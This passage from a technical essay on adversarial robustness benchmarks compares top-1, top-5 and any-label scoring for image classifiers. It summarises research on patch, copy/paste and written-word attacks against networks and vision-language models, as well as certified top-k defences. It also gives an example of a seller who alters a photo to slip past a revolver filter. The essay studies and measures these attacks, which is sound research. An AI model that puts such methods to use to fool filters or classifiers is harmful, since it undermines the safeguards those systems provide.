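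In 71.1% of cases, the new answer was among the five classes that the tested network had ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. One of those five was the correct class, leaving four of the 999 wrong classes, so a wrong answer picked at random would be among them 0.4% of the time. The paper also gives a count of 215,717 for these cases, but that would be 74.6% of the 289,244 cases. The 71.1% figure is probably correct, since the results for the two attack methods, 71.5% and 70.5%, average to 71.1% when weighted by number of examples.

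Ozbulak and colleagues also checked how often the new answer stayed within the same branch of ImageNet's class hierarchy. Of the examples made from photographs of canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine. This is partly because the canine branch has 130 classes, but smaller animal branches also have high rates. The feline branch has only 13 classes, and 51.3% of its examples stayed inside it.

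The pattern is different for manufactured objects. "Electronic equipment" also has 13 classes, but only 12.6% of its examples stayed in the branch, while 64.9% landed in the original top five. At least 52.3% therefore moved to a top-five class outside the branch. The network could have switched from one object on a desk to another, or to a wrong class that it had already ranked highly. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't check whether the photographs showed the newly predicted objects.

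They conclude that many of the apparent successes are "plausible misclassifications". For the dogs, this means that the network named a similar breed. The mistake is understandable, but the new answer is still wrong because a photograph of one Labrador doesn't contain a golden retriever. The 71.1% includes both such mistakes and correct answers about other objects.

The set-up also differs from a robustness benchmark in ways that could raise or lower the figure. The L-infinity attack had a budget of 38/255, nine and a half times the usual 4/255. In the linear example, that would move a gap by almost 6.0, enough for every other listed object to overtake the mouse, but not enough for the toaster to do so. A budget this large should make distant classes easier to reach. But because the attacker never used the tested network's gradients, the change may often have pushed the image only across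 the nearest class boundary. All seven networks also had to classify each photograph correctly, which probably favoured pictures with one clear subject.

No later study appears to have separated answers that name another object in the photograph from answers that merely name a similar class. Some measure only similarity. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) measures how far the attacked answer is in meaning from the correct class, so a T-shirt may be far from a mouse even when both are in the picture. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 classes into 11 groups, such as dogs, devices and vehicles, and requires an attack to move the answer to a different group. Changing a dog to the tennis ball beside it would therefore count as a success, but changing one breed of dog to another would not, even if the second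 breed is absent.

Work on multi-object images comes closer. The method in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (2022) is designed to make classifiers name objects that aren't in the image, so output C would not achieve its goal. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacks models on COCO, whose photographs each have several labels, and measures how well the three highest-scoring classes match those labels on average. This average doesn't show how often the first answer moved from one visible object to another.

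The check would now be fairly easy. ReImageNet covers every validation image, so anyone who saves a model's answers under attack can look each one up in the label set. The results would need careful interpretation, because AutoAttack stops working on an image after its first success. If the saved answer is "computer keyboard", a further search might still have found "toaster".

### The case for counting every change as a failure

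There is a strong argument for scoring output A as a failure even though the keyboard is in the photograph. A person sees no difference between the two versions, so any reason for answering "computer mouse" before the change still applies after it, and the keyboard hasn't become more prominent. The network must have responded to something unrelated to the picture's content, which is the fault robustness tests are supposed to find. Croce and colleagues apply the same principle to visible corruptions such as noise, which they say should not change a classifier's decision.

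The argument assumes that the change doesn't affect the image's content, which isn't guaranteed for very small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network misclassified under attack. People could still recognise the labelled class reliably enough in 1,902 of them, but not in the other 727. Such cases should be rarer on ImageNet, where images are larger and the usual perturbation budget is half as big.

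An attacker can also do harm with correct answers. For example, an online shop might block any listing whose photograph its software classifies as "revolver". A seller photographs a revolver on a desk and alters the image until the software classifies it as "desk". That label is correct, and the shop accepts the listing. A correct label may serve the seller better than a false one, since an employee reviewing the software's decisions would find nothing odd about a photograph of a desk labelled "desk".

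If an attack can change the prediction to another true label, it may also be able to change it to a false one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats forcing one chosen class as a strictly more powerful attack than forcing any change, so a switch to "computer keyboard" doesn't prove that a switch to "toaster" is possible. With ordinary networks, though, it usually is. *Multi-attacks* (2023) shows that one small change, added to many different images at once, can send each image to a separate class of the attacker's choosing. It estimates that there are on the order of 10^100 distinct class regions around a single image. In such a network, it is largely luck whether an attack reaches "computer keyboard" or "toaster" first.

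Top-1 scoring also doesn't require a list of the objects in each photograph. Any rule that accepted a second label would be affected by annotators' disagreements about which labels are valid.

### What the strict rule demands of a crowded photograph

If the aim is a stable answer, the benchmark should measure local robustness instead of robust accuracy. A network that answers "computer keyboard" for the desk photograph, before and after every permitted change, is stable and names an object that is there, but RobustBench counts it as wrong even on the unchanged photograph. The aim of stability doesn't justify giving credit only for "computer mouse".

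Volkov and colleagues say that ImageNet's choice of a single label is often arbitrary. To pass at 4/255, the linear classifier would have to score the mouse more than 0.63 higher than the keyboard, even if both are equally visible. It is reasonable for a network to give equally prominent objects nearly equal scores, but an attacker can then easily reverse their order. The strict rule rewards a network for learning which of the objects was named in the search query.

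Some instability is also unavoidable when a classifier can give only one answer. If a square crop slides across the desk from the mouse to the keyboard in steps of a tiny fraction of a pixel, and the classifier answers "computer mouse" at one end and "computer keyboard" at the other, its answer has to change between two crops that look identical. The halfway crops are ordinary photographs with two right answers, and a benchmark may well contain them. The same kind of change happens when a picture of a dog is gradually blended into one of a cat, but those halfway pictures are artificial and may have no right answer. The researchers Leino and Fredrikson give this difficulty as one reason to relax the definition of robustness.

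The argument that a harmless change is a symptom of a worse one is strongest for ordinary networks, which already score close to zero. The choice of scoring rule matters more for robust networks, some of which may be like the linear example, where an attack can change the answer to "keyboard" but not to "toaster". The top-1 score alone doesn't show whether an attacker can force a false answer, but a direct search can test this by continuing the attack after it finds "keyboard".

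The revolver example is harder to answer. The seller could get the same result without altering a pixel, by placing the revolver where the desk dominates the picture, which suggests that software that gives only one label per photograph is a poor filter even without an attack. But an attacker who can only alter a photograph that someone else took gains real power from being able to switch between true labels. For the shop, a change from "revolver" to "desk" does as much damage as a change from "revolver" to "toaster". Someone searching a photo collection for pictures of desks loses much less when the software labels one "computer keyboard" instead of "computer mouse".

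## If an attacker adds an object to the picture, has the classifier been fooled?

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 4/255 can't add a toaster to the desk photograph. Other attacks limit only how much of the picture may change, and let each pixel in that area change by any amount. The attacker can then put a printed sticker on the table, paste in a picture of another object, or write a word on a note. People notice these changes, and the changes can make the original label incomplete or wrong. When they do, a fair score has to use L(x'), the label set of the altered picture, because L(x) describes the original.

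### The toaster sticker

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, an ordinary ImageNet network, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then placed a printed sticker on the table, and the network classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The sticker, or patch, is the solution to an optimisation problem:

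$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

Here $A$ rotates or rescales the patch $p$ according to $t$ and puts it at location $l$ in photograph $x$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. Gradient descent adjusts the patch's colours until the target class scores well on average across many photographs, locations, angles and sizes. An attacker can therefore print one patch and use it in scenes it was not trained on.

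Brown and colleagues believe that the attack exploits single-label training. A training image may contain several items, but "only one target label is considered true", so the network has to learn to detect the most salient item. They argue that the patch works because it is much more salient to the network than any real object. On this account, the banana drops out of the answer because the network can give only one label and another label now scores higher. They expected a patch to do less damage to an object detector, which lists objects separately and so should report a toaster where the patch is without changing what it reports elsewhere in the picture.

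This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Tsipras and colleagues found that ImageNet's labels don't consistently name the most salient object. Distant changes can also affect detectors. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), pasting an elephant into a picture of a living room made a detector miss a cup and some books elsewhere in the scene and relabel a chair as a couch.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested the salience claim directly in *LaVAN*. They altered whole patched images step by step until the network returned to the original class, and recorded where the changes were largest. If the network had been responding only to the patch, the changes should have been concentrated there, but in some cases they were almost entirely outside it. However, this test shows where changes most easily reverse the prediction, which isn't necessarily where the error came from.

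### Pasted objects

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural picture into another to cause an unexpected misclassification. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) credit earlier work by Carter and colleagues (2019), Mu and Andreas (2020), and Hernandez and colleagues (2022). Their method starts with artificial patches that make a network classify bees as flies. These patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network changed its classification from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

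A person would see a bee and a traffic light, so the classifier's answer, "fly", is wrong even if both objects count as correct answers. The paper also reports that pasting bees into photographs of traffic lights produced "fly". It doesn't claim that these examples are necessarily adversarial, presumably because "fly" is nearly right for a pasted bee.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program starts with artificial patches that make the network predict the target class, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activity inside the network. It skips any image for which the network already ranks the target class in its top ten, so the selected patches mostly shouldn't show the target. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they ran attacks targeting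 the five classes that the network most often confused with it, using ten patches per attack.

Of these 50,000 patches, 6.9% raised the share of photographs classified as the target by at least 50 percentage points. Pasting cats onto envelopes, for example, made the network answer "carton". Of the control patches, which were cut from the centre of photographs of the target class, 10.4% had an effect at least that large. With a control patch, the new answer may be correct, because the picture now contains part of a target object. Top-1 scoring counts the changed answer as an error in both cases. Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. When the photographs showed clothing and the targets were traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the images.

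### Written words

Writing in a picture can mislead some models. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text, learned to read words as well as recognise objects. In one test from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a Chihuahua. Before the change, "Chihuahua" was the top answer with 17.5%. Afterwards, "pizza" had 83.7%, "pretzel" 2% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. The attack succeeds under top-1 scoring but fails under top-5 scoring, because "Chihuahua" is still among the five highest-scoring answers.

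The success rate depends on the word. Across 1,000 validation images, writing "trash" produced the answer "waste container" 95.4% of the time, while "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. Each attack changed about 8% of the pixels.

Newer models are less vulnerable, but not immune. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. For comparison, they painted over the word in the note's colour, so that only the writing differed. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

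Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. Among models that combine vision with a large language model, one small version of LLaVA fell from 98.1% to 39.5%, so it chose the written word more often than the object. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.3% to 91.1%, a loss of about 95 images, and GPT-4o fell from 99.5% to 96.8%, a loss of about 31. Both are older models now, but *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that irrelevant text still disrupts several recent vision-language models.

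The question is which object the picture shows, so the presence of the word "pizza" doesn't justify the answer "pizza". A person can read the word without mistaking it for a meal, and models can learn to do the same. Westerhoff and colleagues found that pairing the vision system with a larger language model made it both better at understanding the text and less likely to be misled by it. *Dyslexify* (2025) takes a cruder approach and switches off the parts of CLIP that pass on written information. This improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text and reduced it by less than 1% on the ordinary version, so the model evidently didn't need to read to recognise most objects.

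### Covered objects

A visible change can also hide the object that the label names. Suppose a photograph labelled "tennis ball" shows a dog beside a small ball, and the attacker's patch covers the ball. A person would now answer "dog". If the classifier also answers "dog", it is right about the altered picture, but top-1 scoring counts this as an error. Top-5 scoring counts the result as correct if "tennis ball" is still among the five highest-scoring classes, even though the ball is hidden.

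Any-label scoring counts a single answer as correct if it is in the picture's label set. Both "dog" and "tennis ball" would be correct with the old label set, but only "dog" would be correct with a new one. If the photograph had shown only the ball, the new label set would be empty and the picture would be useless for the test.

The table compares the scoring rules on these examples. The answers in the second column are what most people would probably say, not survey results.

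| Change, and the classifier's answer | What a person would name | Top-1 | Top-5 | Any-label, with L(x') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patch beside a banana: "toaster" | Banana | Wrong | Right if "banana" is in the top five | Wrong |
| Picture of a toaster pasted beside a banana: "toaster" | Banana and toaster | Wrong | Right if "banana" is in the top five | Right |
| Traffic light pasted beside a bee: "fly" | Bee and traffic light | Wrong | Right if "bee" is in the top five | Wrong |
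| "Pizza" written over a Chihuahua: "pizza" | Chihuahua | Wrong | Right, in third place | Wrong |
| Patch hiding the labelled ball beside a dog: "dog" | Dog | Wrong | Right if "tennis ball" is in the top five | Right |

Any-label scoring gives these results only if someone relabels the altered pictures. With the old labels, it would count "toaster" as an error even when the picture contains a real toaster.

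### ImageNet-Patch

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) is a fixed benchmark for patch attacks. It applies ten ready-made patches to the same 5,000 validation images as RobustBench, so a model can be tested without optimising new patches. The patches' target classes are "soap dispenser", "cornet", "plate", "banana", "cup", "typewriter keyboard", "electric guitar", "hair spray", "sock" and "cellular phone".

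They optimised each patch for 5,000 rounds on 20 photographs from other classes to make three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet) predict the target class. They then applied each patch to all 5,000 images, which produced 50,000 altered images.

A patch measures 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 picture, or about 5% of the area. The program rotates it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifts it by up to 68 pixels from the centre, horizontally and vertically. The limit on the shift keeps the patch away from the edges, but the patch often lands on top of the main object. If every shift is equally likely, an unrotated patch covers the exact centre of the picture about 14% of the time.

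Pintor and colleagues report three measures, each for k = 1, 5 and 10:

- $C_k$, clean accuracy, is top-k accuracy on the unaltered images.
- $R_k$, robust accuracy, is top-k accuracy on the patched images.
- $S_k$, the success rate, is the share of patched images for which the patch's target class is among the k highest-scoring classes.

Here, "robust accuracy" means accuracy on images with fixed patches at random positions. It isn't a worst case over all permitted changes, so a patch made for the tested model could lower it further. The table shows percentages for six of the 15 models they discuss in detail.

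| Network tested | Clean, k = 1 | Robust, k = 1 | Success, k = 1 | Clean, k = 5 | Robust, k = 5 | Success, k = 5 | Clean, k = 10 | Robust, k = 10 | Success, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 | 88.3 | 53.5 | 73.9 | 92.3 | 64.1 | 83.9 |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 | 80.4 | 25.9 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 35.5 | 92.6 |
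| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 89.5 | 70.2 | 32.6 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 48.2 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 | 91.0 | 76.4 | 8.3 | 94.5 | 82.6 | 14.1 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 64.1 | 48.6 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 1.7 | 89.4 | 78.0 | 3.4 |
| Model with much more training data (Yalniz and colleagues) | 81.3 | 72.6 | 2.9 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 21.7 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 32.8 |

All three measures rise with k, so a model can look more robust and more successfully attacked at the same time. This is possible because the original label and the patch's class can both be in the top five, though only one can rank first. For ResNet18, $R_5$ and $S_5$ add up to 127.4%, so both classes must be in the top five for at least 27.4% of the patched images. At k = 10, the same calculation gives at least 48.0%. On those images, the original label is still among the network's top k predictions,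 even if the patch's class ranks first.

The accuracy loss can shrink or grow as k increases. GoogLeNet's loss falls from 22.8 points at k = 1 to 19.3 at k = 5 and 15.4 at k = 10. SqueezeNet's rises from 48.6 points at k = 1 to 54.5 at k = 5, because the patch often pushes the original label out of the top five.

Many of the errors also involve classes other than the patch's target. GoogLeNet predicts the target on only 9.0% of patched images, so at least 13.8 of the 22.8 points it loses must come from other predictions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses 15.5 points and predicts the target on just 0.3% of images. The patch may have hidden the labelled object, or the network may have switched to another object in the photograph or predicted something that isn't there. All of these count as errors in $R_1$, because Pintor and colleagues score the patched images against the original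 labels.

They also tested randomly generated patches, which can hide an object but have no target class. Across 127 models, accuracy followed clean accuracy closely with these patches and less closely with the optimised ones. Subtracting each model's drop in accuracy under random patches from its drop under optimised patches would give a rough estimate of how much the optimised pattern adds to the drop.

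### A correct reading or a defect?

If someone pastes a clearly recognisable toaster beside a banana, the new picture has two correct labels. A classifier that must give one answer can reasonably choose the toaster, and the original picture's "banana" label is no reason to prefer the banana. The classifier hasn't misread the picture, even if the attacker benefits from the changed answer.

A patch that covers a twentieth of the picture can make a network miss an object many times larger. This difference in size doesn't by itself prove a defect, because ImageNet's labels are often for a distinctive object instead of the main one, so training may favor predicting small objects. Comparing the patch with a real object of the same size is more informative.

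Brown and colleagues compared their patch with a picture of a toaster, which was far less effective. In their 2021 experiments, Casper and colleagues pasted photographs of randomly chosen target classes into other photographs, covering a sixteenth of the area. The network's average confidence in the target class was 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even split among 1,000 classes. An average that low means the confidence exceeded 50% in fewer than one picture in 200. Networks therefore don't simply label a picture as whatever object someone adds. The patch triggers a response that a real object of its size almost never does, which is good evidence of a defect.

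Hiding the main object can't be the whole explanation either. Karmon and colleagues placed patches covering about 2% of the picture in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs, where they were unlikely to hide the main object. With ordinary pixel values, the patches made the network predict the target class 74.1% of the time.

### What people's labels would settle

This evidence of a defect would be weaker if the patches looked like their targets. Karmon and colleagues write that Brown's patches resemble the target class to some extent, and that many of their own have features such as fur and eyes, like a miniature version of the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes Brown's patch as not looking like a real object. These descriptions are the researchers' own impressions. If most people who weren't told the target of Brown's patch saw it and called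 it a toaster, "toaster" would belong in the altered picture's label set, and any-label scoring should accept it.

The 2021 paper on copy/paste attacks counts an attack as successful if the network's answer differs from that of an oracle, such as a human. However, the team used the network's own classification of a patch to check whether the patch looked like its target. This is a weak substitute for an oracle because it is unclear whether the network classifies patches correctly.

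Much of the human check for ImageNet-Patch would take little work. There are only ten patches, so a few dozen people could say what each one looks like. The boxes that Volkov and colleagues drew around objects, once adjusted for the crop, could show which patches hide a labelled object completely. People would then need to judge only the partly hidden objects and any answers that name something outside the existing label set.

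Labels alone can't determine which of two visible objects a classifier should name first. Researchers could ask people to pick the main object and count every other answer as an error. "Toaster" would then rarely be correct for a picture of a large banana with a small toaster pasted beside it, but many of ImageNet's original labels would also count as errors.

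## What does top-k scoring forgive under attack, and what does it hide?

Top-k scoring avoids having to decide which visible object a classifier should name first. A classifier passes if the benchmark's label is anywhere among its k highest scores, so a swap between two visible objects usually costs it nothing. Write $T_k(x)$ for the set of k classes with the highest logits. Top-k robust accuracy is the share of images whose original label stays in that set under every permitted change:

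$$\text{top-}k\text{ robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : y_i \in T_k(x') \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

With k = 1, the top-k score under attack is ordinary robust accuracy. The score can't fall as k grows, because a label in the top three is also in the top five.

An attacker succeeds by finding one altered image on which at least k other classes outscore $y$. In the linear version of the desk photograph, the keyboard could overtake the mouse with a budget of about 2/255. At k = 5, the T-shirt, the fifth-ranked rival, must also overtake the mouse. That takes at least 22/255, and possibly more, because the same change must put all five rivals above the mouse. At the usual budget of 4/255, this classifier fails the image under top-1 scoring but passes under top-5.

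The three attacked outputs for the desk photograph score as follows.

| Output | First answer | Rank of "computer mouse" | Absent objects in the top five | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer keyboard | 2 | None | Wrong | Right |
| B | Toaster | 2 | Toaster | Wrong | Right |
| C | Desk | 6 | None | Wrong | Wrong |

Top-5 scoring passes output A, as it should. It also passes B, whose first answer is an object that isn't there, and fails C, whose five answers are all correct. Failing C is defensible, since the mouse's logit fell by five points while the photograph looked the same, but failing C while passing B is much harder to defend.

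*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) suggests reporting the rank of the true class after the attack, which gives the result for every k at once. If the true class ends up 20th, the attack has succeeded at k = 10 and failed at k = 30. The rank still can't separate A from B, because it doesn't depend on which classes are above the true class.

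### Attacks that aim at the top five

Measuring top-5 robust accuracy requires separate attacks. AutoAttack stops perturbing an image as soon as the top prediction changes, which often leaves the original label in second place. Top-5 accuracy computed from its saved images would therefore be too high.

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, measured where the original label ranks after ordinary attacks. They attacked a ResNet-50 that had not been adversarially trained, using 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attack in the table searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and a longer search finds smaller changes.

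| Attack | Top-1 success | Label still in the top five | Average rank of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, long search | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, short search | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 80.7% | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| PGD, ten steps | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 1.9% | 404.4 |

Top-5 scoring forgives most of the damage when an attacker makes the smallest change that works, but very little when the attacker uses the whole budget. The last three attacks could change each colour value by about 16/255, four times the usual budget. PGD pushed the label out of the top five in 93.3% of cases, although it is not designed to fill those places with other labels.

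An attack can push the true label further down the ranking by using a loss designed to do so. Cross-entropy mostly raises the logit of the most probable wrong class. Zhang, Benz and colleagues subtract from it the average cross-entropy over all classes, which makes the attack raise every wrong class's logit equally. In their three-class example, the true class has a probability of 0.64 and the wrong classes have 0.29 and 0.07. Cross-entropy raises the wrong classes' logits in proportion to those probabilities, while the new loss raises both by 0.33.

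kFool, which Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) present in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, works with distances to class boundaries. It builds on DeepFool, a top-1 attack that treats each boundary as flat and steps towards the nearest one. A step towards one boundary can lead away from another, so kFool takes the directions to the k nearest boundaries, scales them to equal length and adds them up. It moves the image along the sum and repeats until the class has left the top k. The class in question is the network's own first answer on the unaltered image, not the benchmark's label, so the reported success rates measure a loss of stability and not a loss of accuracy.

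Tursynbek and colleagues also used kFool to build a single pattern that works on most images. They built it from 10,000 ImageNet photographs for k = 3, limited it to 10/255 per colour value, and added it to 40,000 other photographs. It pushed the original answer out of the top three on 67.2% of images for a ResNet-18, 73.2% for a VGG-16 and 85.5% for a MobileNetV2. For these ordinary networks, accepting the top three answers instead of only the first gives little protection, even against an attacker who never sees the image.

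An ordered top-k attack has a harder goal, which is to make the network return k wrong classes chosen by the attacker, in the attacker's chosen order. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) uses the fact that a network's last layer is linear, so the required order can be written as linear conditions on the inputs to that layer. It finds the nearest inputs that meet the conditions, changes the image slightly to move the layer's inputs towards them, and repeats. On a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, it made four networks return the same 20 randomly chosen classes in the same order, starting with "sea cucumber", "barrow" and "odometer".

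Three comparisons show how much larger the change has to be for k = 5. The sizes are averages over successful attacks, and each row has its own scale and search effort, so only the ratios can be compared across rows.

| Source | Network | Goal at k = 5 | L2 size, top-1 | L2 size, top-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Remove the first answer from the top five | 0.0024 of the image's size | 0.0061 of the image's size | 2.5 |
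| Zhang and Wu | ResNet-50 | Five random classes in order | 0.472 | 1.35 | 2.9 |
| Paniagua and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Five random classes in order | 1.44 | 2.54 | 1.8 |

These ratios probably overstate the protection. kFool is fast but doesn't find the smallest change. In a separate test, a slower Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to k = 5 needed changes about half as large, though it took 33.3 seconds per image compared with kFool's 0.68. The other two rows make the attacker promote random classes, which top-5 scoring doesn't require. When Zhang and Wu chose the five wrong classes that already scored highest, the average size of the change fell from 1.35 to 0.65. The easiest single targets they tried needed an average change of 0.32, so filling the whole top five required a change about twice as large as taking first place.

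All three rows describe ordinary networks. Tursynbek and colleagues found that kFool also needs a larger change to fool adversarially trained networks, even though the training uses only top-1 attacks. It is less clear how the ratio changes for robust networks. In the linear desk example, the ratio is at least 11 because the mouse and the keyboard are nearly tied and the T-shirt is far behind.

### Proving that a label stays in the top k

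An attack can show that a label leaves the top k, but it can't prove that the label stays there. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) provides such a proof. The method builds a new classifier from any existing one. It makes 100,000 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and counts the existing classifier's first answer for each copy as a vote. The new classifier's top-k answer is the k classes with the most votes.

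Because the votes are a sample, the program computes a lower bound $\underline{p}_y$ on the original label's true share of the votes and an upper bound on each rival's share. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 99.9%.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which limits how far an attacker can shift the votes. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If a class or group of classes has a share $p$ of the votes, an L2 change of size $R$ can't push that share below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma)$ or above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + R/\sigma)$.

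To remove the label, the attacker needs k rivals above it. Take the k rivals with the highest upper bounds, pick the $t$ lowest of them, and let $q_t$ be the sum of their bounds. However those $t$ rivals divide their votes, at least one has no more than a $t$-th of the total. If the label's worst-case share exceeds that amount for some $t$ between 1 and k, the label keeps its place. The certified radius is the value of $R$ at which the two sides meet:

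$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}_y) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1 \le t \le k}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Jia and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the underlying classifier, no one can certify a larger radius from the same bounds.

Suppose the desk photograph's votes go 40% to the mouse, 35% to the keyboard, 10% to the desk, 6% to the phone, 5% to the sweatshirt, 3% to the T-shirt and 1% to other classes. With σ = 0.5, and ignoring sampling error, the certified radius is 0.03 for k = 1 and 0.42 for k = 5. The close split between the mouse and the keyboard makes the top-1 radius very small but has little effect on the top-5 radius.

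On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and an L2 radius of 0.5, Jia and colleagues certify 46.6% of images at top-1, 57.8% at top-3 and 62.8% at top-5. They also report that the gaps between the three scores are about as wide under attack as without one. Most of the 16-point gain from top-1 to top-5 therefore seems to come from top-5 accuracy already being higher on unaltered images, rather than from attacks causing harmless swaps like the one between mouse and keyboard.

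The radius is also small. Changing every colour value of a 224-pixel-square picture by 4/255 makes an L2 change of about 6.1, twelve times the radius. The figures date from December 2019, so they don't cover newer networks and training methods.

A second certificate covers attackers who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace the noise with blanking, so each copy of an ImageNet picture keeps 1,000 random pixels and loses the rest. If the picture has 50,176 pixels and the attacker changes five, about 9.6% of the copies contain a changed pixel, so no class can gain or lose more than about 9.6 percentage points of the vote. With five changed pixels, the method certifies 60.8% of 500 test images at top-1 and 69.2% at top-3. It offers no guarantee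 against a 2,500-pixel sticker like those in ImageNet-Patch, because practically every copy would contain part of the sticker.

Both certificates protect one label's place in the list. A certified image can still have a toaster in first place, as in output B.

### How much the list changes

ImageNet-P, the collection of slowly changing image sequences, comes with a measure of the list itself. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), in which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it, argues that small changes shouldn't shuffle the top five chaotically or make classes drop in and out. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the top-5 distance starts from the average difference between neighbouring frames:

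$$\frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} d\big(\tau(x_j),\, \tau(x_{j-1})\big)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes for frame $x$, and $d$ compares the top fives of two rankings. In noise sequences, where neighbouring frames have no connection in time, each frame's ranking is compared with the first frame's. Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide the result by AlexNet's, an early ImageNet network, and average over the types of change. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) lists ten types, including motion blur, snow and rotation. A companion measure, the flip rate, tracks only the top prediction.

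The distance would register the toaster's arrival in output B, which top-5 accuracy misses, but also the harmless swap in A. Since the formula contains no label, a network that gave the same five wrong answers for every frame would get a perfect score. The measure averages over ready-made sequences, so it gives no information about the worst change an attacker could find.

### What the spare places excuse

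Top-k scoring allows the same number of guesses however many objects an image contains. In ReImageNet, 31,448 validation images have exactly one valid label, so top-5 scoring leaves four guesses for classes that aren't in the photograph. Given a picture that shows only a golden retriever, a network passes even if it ranks "toaster" first and "golden retriever" fifth. Another 970 images have six or more valid labels, and on these a network could fill its top five with correct answers and still fail. Images on which k = 5 must be too generous therefore outnumber those on which it can be too strict in this way by about 32 to 1. A smaller k would excuse fewer errors on single-label images but fail more correct lists on crowded ones.

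The meaning of k also depends on the number of classes. If all classes are equally common, a program that returns the same five classes for every image has a top-5 robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues certify 67.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 57.8% of ImageNet images at top-3 and an L2 radius of 0.5. These figures are not directly comparable, because a fixed list of three classes would get 30% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet.

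How useful the extra places are depends on how the list is used. Tursynbek and colleagues point to search engines, recommendation systems and commercial image-labelling services, which show users several results. A person who sees "toaster, computer mouse, computer keyboard" can ignore the toaster, but software that acts on the first answer can't. In the earlier example of the online shop that blocks revolvers, a seller who gets "desk" into first place evades the block, yet top-5 scoring records no failure if "revolver" is still in the top five. The shop could instead block any listing with "revolver" in the top five. Top-5 robust accuracy on photographs of revolvers would then measure the shop's protection quite well, but the shop would also turn away innocent listings for which "revolver" ranked fourth.

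Top-k scoring is harder to apply to language models that accept images, because they answer in words and don't normally rank a fixed list of classes. A tester can ask for five guesses, but the score then depends partly on the wording of the request and on how the tester matches the guesses to ImageNet's class names, so it isn't comparable with a top-5 score computed from logits.

### Do models change places when k changes?

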